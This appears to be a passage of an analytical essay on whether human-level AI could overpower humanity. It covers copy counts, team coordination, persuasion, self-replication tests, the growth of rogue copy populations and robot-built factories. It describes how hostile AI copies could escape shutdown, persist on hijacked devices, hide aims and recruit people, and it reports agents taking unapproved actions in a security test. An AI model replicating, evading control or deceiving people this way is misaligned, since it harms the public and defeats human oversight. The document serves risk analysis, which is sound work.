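| Karnofsky's training run (10^30 operations) | 320 million for a year |
| A tenth of that compute, with copies ten times as costly to run | 3.2 million for a year |
| Largest known training run (5 × 10^26 operations) | 160,000 for a year |
| All AI chips in the 2026 AI Index, at full paper speed | 340 million at once |
| The same chips at a tenth of paper speed | 34 million at once |
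| Chips made with memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, running today's top models | 33–171 million at once |

The last row is the most useful because it reflects the cost of running real models. But those models can't do everything a capable person can do from a computer, and a model that could might cost more to run.

No single AI would have all this hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company with a tenth of the capacity in the last row could run about 3 to 17 million agents. Spare chips are hard to find, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that a shortage will soon raise the price of using the best models. A hostile AI would have to outbid paying customers or take chips that were already in use.

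These limits are loosening. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li expects the pace to slow. Each copy may also do more than one person's work. *Counting AGIs* opens with a passage by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes that a training cluster of about 2027 could run "millions of instances" of a model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Hardware limits are therefore a weak objection to the idea that millions of copies could run, but a stronger objection to the idea that hundreds of millions could run in secret.

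### Is a population of copies already a superintelligence?

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* imagines a "supercolony" of human minds running as software. Their identical values might make them extraordinarily good at working together. They could run much faster than people and test risky improvements on copies of themselves. Its guess is that such AIs could kill everyone before anyone built a much smarter one. They would need to take over their servers, but running many fast copies might take much less computing power than training a smarter successor.

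A commenter objected that a system equal to all of humanity put together, with perfect coordination, is "literally a superintelligence", not human-level AI. The commenter added that the first human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person, perhaps for decades, because someone would pay enormous sums to build it before it could run at a useful speed.

The point about speed now looks weak, since today's models read and write much faster than people do. The point about coordination is good, because a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to perform well as a whole. Copies that duplicate each other's work or wait for each other to act wouldn't qualify, no matter how many there were.

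Large groups of agents can achieve a lot. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so how much of the idea came from the agents is in dispute. Mathematics also suits large groups unusually well, because agents can try many approaches at once and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Agents plotting to take over the world could check their plan only by trying it.

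Identical copies of an AI tend to crowd into the same choice, a weakness that a mixed group of people does not have. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found this in groups of nine agents that ran the same model, received the same information and each chose between options. Agents running a model called Sol did better when they had something to tell them apart. Their groups completed 6.00 tasks on average when the agents were given no number, 7.25 when each agent was given a different number, and 5.12 when all nine were given the same number. Different numbers did not help agents running another model, Haiku, which all made the same choice every time.

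The same problem affects research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a second research team adds little if it repeats the first team's work. Copies of one model share biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they won't leave to found a competitor. Developers may eventually make groups of AIs more varied than groups of people.

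### How agents behave in teams

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that agents in teams often fail to act on problems that are no single agent's responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

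With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was only about 1 point with one older model and about 5 with another, but on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they found a problem they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The teams matched the single agent when the researchers had the manager write a safety document and put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety.

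In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent its own user to serve and had the agents share a scarce resource. In one test, between 4 and 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and serving every user achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

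Having a lead helped teams of every size, and teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when their leads were told to rank jobs by value. In a simulated clinic with 17 to 52 agents, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent.

Neither study closely matches a hostile population. The agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested served different users, whereas hostile copies would share a goal. The agents in the sepsis study did share a task, but they still neglected work that wasn't assigned to anyone. A hostile group could likewise fail at something like staying hidden, which would depend on every member. But the remedies were a leader, a written plan and clear instructions, which any competent organisation already uses and human-level AIs would know about. A population of copies might act like a well-run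 government agency with millions of tireless staff, though probably not like a single mind. Some governments have killed millions of people despite far from perfect coordination.

### What thinking can't speed up

Even a well-organised population of AIs might not turn its numbers into power as fast as Karnofsky suggests. Researchers now publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, but scientific and economic progress has not obviously sped up. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that progress often has to wait for earlier ideas and better instruments.

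This argument now looks weak in mathematics, where AI is solving famous problems within days, but mathematicians need little besides thought. Weapons also require factories, materials and testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Someone designing a new biological weapon would need laboratory experiments to learn whether it worked, and faster thinking wouldn't make cells or animals respond faster. Trammell similarly argues that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

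Defenders of the argument reply that faster thinking would shorten many of the steps, because the AIs could plan experiments better and share the results immediately. This is plausible, but faster thinking could more easily cut decades to years than years to weeks. Hostile AIs could avoid much of the delay only by using weapons and factories that already exist.

The AIs would also be limited in how much money they could earn and keep. If 320 million copies each earned $20,000 a year, they would take in over $6 trillion, more than Germany's annual output. But that many new workers and traders would drive down wages and use up trading opportunities, so the last million copies would earn much less than the first. Governments can freeze bank accounts and blockade or sanction any territory the AIs openly controlled. These measures work only once governments know which accounts and territory to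 target, so the AIs would be safest while they were still small.

### Could AI recruit enough people?

Until robots can do the physical work, a hostile AI would need people to do it. Leaders such as Napoleon and Hitler won followers through speeches, personal presence and a record of success. Sceptics doubt that an AI could inspire similar loyalty through a screen. An AI could rule through a human figurehead, as powerful advisers have often done, but it would then depend on the figurehead's loyalty.

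AI is already better than skilled people at persuading others in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Its advantage seemed to come from producing more information, faster, rather than from deeper insight into people. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

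Hidden persuasion works much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave people a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about as much as campaign advertisements move opinions of a candidate, and the true effect could be close to zero. A single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved people about ten times as much.

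A hostile AI would have to hide its aims, but not its attempts to persuade people. It could openly offer a landlord a good price for a warehouse or ask for donations to a fake charity. Most of the people it needed at first would only have to do ordinary jobs for ordinary pay, without knowing who employed them. But to seize a government, the AI would need much more than donations or changed opinions. It would need people who stayed loyal for years at the risk of prison or death, and no experiment has shown that a chatbot can win that kind of loyalty.

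## Can AI systems copy themselves and keep running?

A program needs only another computer to make a copy of itself, and if one copy survives an attempt to delete them all, it can start copying itself again. A bomb can't make more bombs, and an army that has lost a division needs recruits and months of training to replace it.

The world's AI chips could run many millions of copies, but most are in data centres whose owners can switch them off. Copies on unmonitored machines would be harder to stop. Air, Reworr and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that once an agent leaves the computers it started on and begins replicating, "there is no single off switch". Past safety policies at OpenAI and Anthropic listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require safeguards.

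Copying software onto existing computers is much easier than building new ones. A program could spread within weeks to computers that people took years to make, but it couldn't spread beyond them, and it would still need people to keep the power on and replace broken parts. To do without people, an AI would need machines that can build other machines.

### What replication involves

Autonomous replication takes more than copying a file. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, divide the job into four parts:

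- Obtaining resources means getting money and computing power, for example by renting a server. The seller may ask for proof of identity.
- Obtaining the weights means getting hold of the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. An AI whose developer keeps them secret would have to smuggle them out, but anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model.
- Replicating onto new machines means installing the model and starting a working copy.
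- Persisting means keeping the copy running for a long time, even if accounts expire or people try to remove it.

An AI that manages only the first three has made a copy that may be gone by the next day.

### When does a population of copies grow?

A population of AI copies grows only if new copies start faster than old ones stop. People may find and delete copies, and a copy that rents its server will stop when it can't pay the bill. Suppose, for illustration, that each week the population gains 10% in new copies and loses 8% of its existing ones. It then grows by 2% a week and doubles in about 35 weeks. If it loses 12% instead, it shrinks by 2% a week.

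At 2% growth a week, a single copy would take more than 13 years to become a million, which gives people plenty of time to notice. But a million copies shrinking by 2% a week would also take about 13 years to die out, and they could recover if people stopped looking for them. To get rid of a million copies in about six months, people would have to remove half of them every week.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that no decisive barrier seems to stop AIs outside human control from multiplying until they match thousands or millions of people. METR at first expected a lack of income to hold them back, but then found many areas where even fairly weak agents might earn money. That doesn't show that new copies would start faster than existing ones stopped. Buying computing power leaves records, and sellers could refuse customers they can't identify.

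The rates could also change as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled agents that break into computers to run more agents. In each round of attempts, a population of N agents changes by:

N × (κp − μ)

The population grows only if p is greater than μ/κ, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds for each existing agent, and μ is the share of agents that stop running. When each agent works alone, p doesn't depend on the number of agents, N, so a small population grows or shrinks at the same rate as a large one. When agents pool their work, p rises with N, so a population that would shrink at one size can grow at a larger one.

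In one of their examples, attempts have to succeed 20% of the time for the population to grow. A group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, so it shrinks. Each doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by only about a fortieth, but the success rate still reaches 20% at about 463 agents. Any larger group grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable. This threshold depends heavily on how much collaboration helps. Halving that benefit in the formula raises the threshold to about 13,400 agents, and doubling it lowers the threshold to about 86.

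Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that any real population is near such a threshold. They assume that agents never run short of computers to take over, and that a large population loses no greater a share of its agents than a small one. The second assumption is doubtful, because ten thousand hijacked servers will probably attract more attention than ten. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, which would make collaboration less useful. The theory is still a good reason not to rely on tests of small groups. OpenAI has published results on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents, although it set about 10,000 to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

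### What have tests found?

Whether an AI counts as able to replicate itself depends on how much of the process the test covers. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China claimed that two open-weight models, both weaker than the best models of the time, had copied themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay on that result, suggests asking which of several red lines a system has crossed.

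Black and colleagues tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups, but on only 9 when the tasks were at their hardest. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on 7% of independent tries would meet it, and outside a test each failure might alert someone. The models could start copies on rented cloud computers and copy model weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

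Later models did much better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. By then the best models were fairly good at obtaining money and computers, but they still had trouble starting copies on new machines and keeping them running. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an AI had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts and could try each only once, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

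*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also found that models had difficulty persisting. It tested eight models on five tasks, from duplicating a file to copying a program onto a neighbouring machine. The models succeeded in 26 of 40 cases, and three completed every task. They had the most trouble when a copy had to outlast the program that started it or reach another machine. The test did not cover obtaining money or computers. The test machines also had only about a gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of such models, so the agents copied the small program that directs a model rather than the model itself. The overall score rewards speed and economy so heavily that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite completing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two and tied for first.

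In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that AI agents had copied themselves, weights included, from one test computer to the next without human help. Within a year, success rates had risen from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Outside experts replied that the researchers had told the models to replicate and had made the test machines easy to break into. The result is therefore strong evidence that models can now carry out every step of copying themselves, but it does little to show that they could do so on defended machines.

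All of these tests asked the models to copy themselves, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence that any had tried to do so spontaneously. But in July 2026, agents in an AISI security test took unapproved actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and that the investigation found no resulting harm. The incident didn't involve replication or escape from the test environment, but it makes it harder to assume that an AI able to replicate would do so only on request.

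### Could small models spread across household devices?

The most capable models are hard to hide because they have to run in data centres. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Even at one byte per parameter, a model that size would take up more than 5,000 gigabytes. Small models are easier to hide because they can run in many more places, including on televisions, which most people don't monitor closely.

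In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of this possibility. One test split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran but produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or roughly 18 words a minute. In another test, a program had to spread through a simulated network of eight devices and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them.

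Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small models kept improving at the same rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 and might be able to replicate themselves soon afterwards. They also found that copies could learn from earlier ones. When small models left notes for their successors, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

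Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, replied that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software had launched the programs with instructions to spread, and the target devices had no password. The instructions don't matter much, since the experiment tested ability and not motive, but the missing password is a bigger problem because the programs didn't need to break in. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers called their results an upper bound for this reason. Some household devices do lack passwords, however.

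The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics also objected that the controlling model ran on other computers. This seems the most serious objection, because the main reason to worry was the lack of an off switch. If the model that plans the attack runs in a data centre, switching off that data centre stops the spread. The experiment shows that a capable model can install small models on cheap devices, but it does not yet show that the small models can continue without the capable one.

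### How would an AI worm differ from an ordinary one?

Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without human help, have existed for decades and need no intelligence. One expert quoted by Live Science described the Palisade result as "a worm with a planner attached".

A worm with an AI planner would be harder to stop. An ordinary worm can use only the methods its author gave it, so it stops spreading once enough people fix the flaws it relies on. An AI could look for another way in, and it might also work out how to use devices the worm's author had never heard of. In Anthropic's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

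But a planner is also very large. An ordinary worm can be small enough to cross a network almost unnoticed and run on nearly any device, while the model file in the Palisade experiment was about 119 gigabytes. Moving files that large around a company's network would probably look suspicious. A small model would be easier to move but slow to spread. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months, whereas the fastest ordinary worms have spread worldwide within hours. Two months is long enough for manufacturers to release fixes for many devices, though owners often never install them.

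So an AI worm would probably spread more slowly than the worst ordinary worms but last longer. It would also be harder to clean up, because people would have to guess which methods the surviving copies might try next.

### How much harm would copying do by itself?

Copying multiplies what a program can already do. If a model can't plan a theft or run a business, a million copies of it will mostly fail too, and the models that are easiest to hide are the least capable. When Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. A model that could do a professional's work would be far more dangerous, but for now it would need expensive hardware whose owners would want to know who was using it.

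Without money, copies would have to run on stolen computers and would lose them whenever the owners noticed. Without physical reach, they could kill people only by interfering with things that depend on computers, such as hospitals and power grids. In 2017, the WannaCry worm forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. An AI worm might cause wider and longer disruption, but it's hard to see how it would kill tens of millions of people, as the world wars did, unless it cut off food, water or power across whole countries for weeks.

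The danger also depends on what the copies are trying to do. The "Rogue Replication Timeline" for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, describes about 100,000 rogue copies running by November 2026. Of these, 70% are trying to earn money, 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare and only 3% have destructive goals. Nobody has found such a population, which is some evidence that the scenario was too fast, though copies that were good at hiding would be hard to detect.

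Replication makes a hostile AI more dangerous mainly by giving it time. A developer that discovers a dangerous model on its own servers can switch it off, but copies elsewhere could survive for years and replace themselves with better models. In the same scenario, a more capable model leaks in early 2027 and replaces most of the rogue copies, whose number rises to about a million. People who had tolerated the weak copies as a nuisance would then face strong ones that already had computers, accounts and income. But before the stronger model leaked, its developers could have used it to find and fix the insecure machines.

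## Could AI build and run factories without people?

A million copies of an AI would still need chips, electricity and cooling, and would depend on people to make the chips, run the power stations and replace whatever breaks. If everyone suddenly died, power grids would probably start to collapse within days, and most of the copies would then stop running. An AI that wanted to survive, or had any goal that takes years, would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until machines could replace them.

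Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky borrowed, calls AI that has reached that point "self-sufficient". In a January 2026 essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the AIs would need robots to repair the power lines, the buildings and each other. They could at first grow by improving their software to fit more copies onto the same chips. Eventually they'd have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations.

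Under this definition, an AI that could run a power station through robots isn't self-sufficient while people still run the power stations. Cotra doubts that people would keep doing such work for long once AI could do it. AI companies already automate as much of their own work as they can, and she expects regulation, habit and physical obstacles to delay them by no more than a couple of years.

An AI's dependence on people protects us less than it seems to. The AI might overestimate how well it could manage alone, or have a goal that it could achieve by dying along with everyone else. It could also kill a tenth of humanity and still have more than 7 billion people to keep the power on. Cotra points out that an AI could also take control of the world and make people keep working. An AI probably couldn't deliberately cause human extinction and survive until it was self-sufficient, but it could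 cause a global catastrophe or permanently disempower humanity before then.

### Robots without nanotechnology

In some well-known extinction scenarios, a superintelligence needs no factories because it designs nanotechnology, microscopic machines that copy themselves. Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that ordinary robots would be enough. He imagines a world where nobody can build superintelligence or nanotechnology. An AI takes power in one country and rules through human puppets. It then builds robots that build more robots, including humanoid ones to operate machines designed for people, and finally attacks everyone else.

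Turchin guesses that the robots might take about a year to build, and that chip plants would be the main difficulty. A year seems far too short, because he also expects the robot economy to grow to about the size of the world economy. Suppose the AI's country started with a tenth of world output and robots already did all its work. Even if its economy doubled every year, which no country's economy has ever done, it would need more than three years to reach that size.

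Other governments would have many signs to look for in that time. A chip plant is harder to hide than a stolen copy of an AI on someone else's server, because it has a fixed location, uses a great deal of electricity and needs machines that very few companies make. Turchin suggests building underground but admits that hiding would be difficult. He also notes that the AI would be most vulnerable during construction because, unlike people, it needs a constant supply of electricity. This scenario resembles an ordinary arms build-up in that other countries could monitor, sanction or bomb it.

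### One AI and two robots

In one thought experiment, an AI starts with much less. Everyone dies, and an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann survives on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, and each extra chip and panel can run another copy of the AI. They also build new robots from scavenged parts and repair each other. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips reportedly last for decades, so the AI has a long time to learn to make its own.

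An AI's chip industry could also be much simpler than today's. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns than the best machines in modern plants and are far easier to build, but they work very slowly. An AI with no competitors might make up for this by filling square kilometres of warehouse with millions of them, which no company would do.

A sceptic objected that the power grid would fail within two weeks. But the AI in the story doesn't use the grid, and a resourceful electrical engineer could power a chip from a solar panel using car batteries and spare electronics. The sceptic then agreed that the AI could rebuild its supply chains, painfully and slowly, but still argued that in a real takeover, automating enough of the economy would be harder than killing people.

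The thought experiment makes survival without people look easier than it would be. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, while a rooftop solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip needs about ten panels. A model with 5 trillion parameters (some of the largest may have more) would need at least 63 of these chips to hold its weights and more than 600 panels to power them. The first two robots would also have to keep working until they had built a third. This might be possible, but a patient AI would wait a few years for better robots while people kept supplying its power.

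### Do robots lack brains or bodies?

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how long AI would have to wait to become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree mainly about how quickly the physical world can change, and less about how clever AI will become.

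Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does, as she believes it did with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the hardware isn't good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can lift something fragile without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars add radar to their cameras.

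Remote control can separate the hardware problem from the software problem, because a person does the robot's thinking. Students have built robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person operates them, even though the robots have no fingers. This supports Cotra's view for household tasks, but repairing a chip-making machine is much harder than cooking a meal.

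Gemini Robotics 2, a Google DeepMind model from July 2026, can control a humanoid's whole body and adapts to a new type of robot within a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. It is less reliable at controlling hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that, in the company's tests, a robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It succeeded in 40% of attempts with a ziplock bag and 32% with a dustpan. The hand can grip and turn a bulb, but screwing one in also requires lining up the thread, and these results don't show whether the robot failed because it couldn't sense the thread or because the model didn't produce the right movements.

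Lee concedes that clumsy hands might not matter much if robots were cheap and reliable. People could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

### How long does a robot last?

Lee worries more about reliability. A prototype robot might cost $1 million, run for an hour or two on one charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. They worked well and the company has grown, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that the cost of repairs and human helpers kept profits low.

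To sustain themselves, robots would also have to keep up with their own repairs. If each robot works for seven days before it breaks, and fixing it takes two days of another robot's work, repairs use up two-sevenths of the robots' labour. If each repair took more than seven days' work, including the time spent making spare parts, the robots would break down faster than they could fix each other, however intelligent the AI controlling them.

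Factory trials have begun, but they provide little evidence about wear. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. A humanoid robot running its models sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with 96% success. The Chinese news site Phoenix notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google did not say how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept pace with the line. If a robot picked up one bracket every 30 seconds and failed 4% of the time, someone would have to step in about five times an hour.

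### Chip plants and distant mines

Even durable robots would need to know how to run a factory. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that aren't in any textbook, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from malfunctioning.

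Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and American plants struggle to find trained staff, so there is money in training AI to do the work. Lee isn't sure that automation would solve these problems. He expects machines already do most of the routine work and people are there mainly to fix faults.

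Whether AI could run factories without people depends largely on what it had already learned to do before they were gone. If it had run the plants for years, including during breakdowns, little knowledge would disappear with the staff. But if people had still handled the faults, the AI would lose the knowledge it most needed, even if robots had done 99% of the work.

Lee makes a similar argument about the rest of the economy. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. If a chip plant needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at the mine to do what the machines can't. Specialised machines are usually cheaper than humanoids, so he expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn to do the remaining work, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history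 at around the same time from the same broad training.

An AI could also try to shorten the supply chain. One engineer has proposed a metal box a metre across, containing robot arms and miniature machine tools, that would build a copy of itself from about 60 kilograms of parts. A machinist would need about a year to build a full-size machine shop. The engineer assumes that tools one-fifth the size work five times as fast, that running around the clock cuts the time by another factor of four, and that clumsiness doubles it. On these assumptions, the box would copy itself in a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

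By weight, 98% of the inputs would be steel and lubricant, but the other 2% includes electronics, which the box can't make. The box would also have to run unattended, which is difficult. One company spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. It often managed runs of six hours or more without anyone's help, but it still needed people.

### How many people would an AI still need?

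Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running. A hostile AI wouldn't need to replace them all. If it needed only a few thousand people, it might find enough willing helpers or force people to work.

Lee agrees that AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts that a few thousand workers would ever be enough, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. He thinks a society run this way would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

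The number matters because it affects how much bargaining power people would have. Tens of millions of workers in many countries could strike, sabotage machines or stop cooperating, and governments have found far smaller groups hard to control. A few thousand guarded workers could do much less. Nobody has measured the number properly. Cotra would like someone to map every job in the AI supply chain and track how many people are still needed.

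### The industrial explosion

Robots that could build more robots might multiply very quickly. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note that they describe as rough, divide this process into three stages:

- In AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work and AI tells them how to do it better.
- In fully autonomous robot factories, robots and other machines do all the work, including making more robots and factories.
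- In nanotechnology, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI advice could make the average worker about twice as productive, bringing them closer to today's best workers. Better management could triple output, since the best firms produce roughly three times as much as the average firm. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce by joining it. Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round to about 10.

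A tenfold gain is probably too high an estimate. Well-run firms produce more partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the two effects counts some of the gain twice. Doubling the workforce also won't double output unless there are enough machines and materials for everyone. But even a smaller gain would matter, because a human-level AI that controlled a country could attempt this stage with the workers already there and no new robots.

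### Where does a one-year doubling time come from?

For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the first doubling would take if AI could control today's machines as well as people do. Their preferred method compares the value of factories with the value they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value produced per year

A factory worth $1 billion that produced $1 billion of new machinery a year could pay for a second factory in a year. Davidson and Hadshar write that US manufacturers produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of capital, but both figures should be in trillions. Official output was $2,684.5 billion, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added* (2025), and the official capital figures in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* add up to about $5,464 billion. Because both figures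 are off by the same factor, dividing capital by output still gives a doubling time of about two years. The note's summary table prints this fraction upside down, but the calculation uses it correctly.

They then argue that clever AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they expect the savings from running factories day and night to outweigh it. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

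The official data suggest other adjustments to the two-year figure. If each new factory started producing as soon as it was finished, compound growth would cut the figure to about 1.4 years. Including mining raises it from two years to 2.4, because more factories need more raw materials and mining uses much more capital per dollar of output. The formula also counts each dollar of output as a dollar of new machinery, but nearly half of US manufacturing output is goods such as food, fuel and medicine, and a cereal factory can't switch to making electric motors.

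The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock would do three times as much, and skilled AI control might double that, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot's makers can use existing factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that building new ones quickly would raise the doubling time to between one and two years, and that removing the cost of human thinking would bring it back to about one year. They trust this method less than the first. Robots would also earn much less than $40,000 for a year of human work once millions of them were competing for it.

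A year is probably an optimistic estimate. The first doubling takes on the order of a year in the note's main text, but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. Sales of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years at their fastest. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

### From ten thousand robots to a hundred million

Cotra says companies make thousands to tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Davidson and Hadshar say fewer than 100,000 had ever been made by May 2025. If the world had 10,000 robots good enough to replace human workers, reaching 100 million would take 13.3 doublings, or about 13 years at one doubling a year.

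Growth might speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. In the economy as a whole, the figure is about three. At that rate, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. If the pattern continued, 13 doublings would take about 5.7 years.

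| Time for the first doubling | Years to 100 million at a constant rate | Growth rate doubles after every five doublings | Growth rate doubles after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 26.6 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| 6 years | 80 | 50 | 34 |

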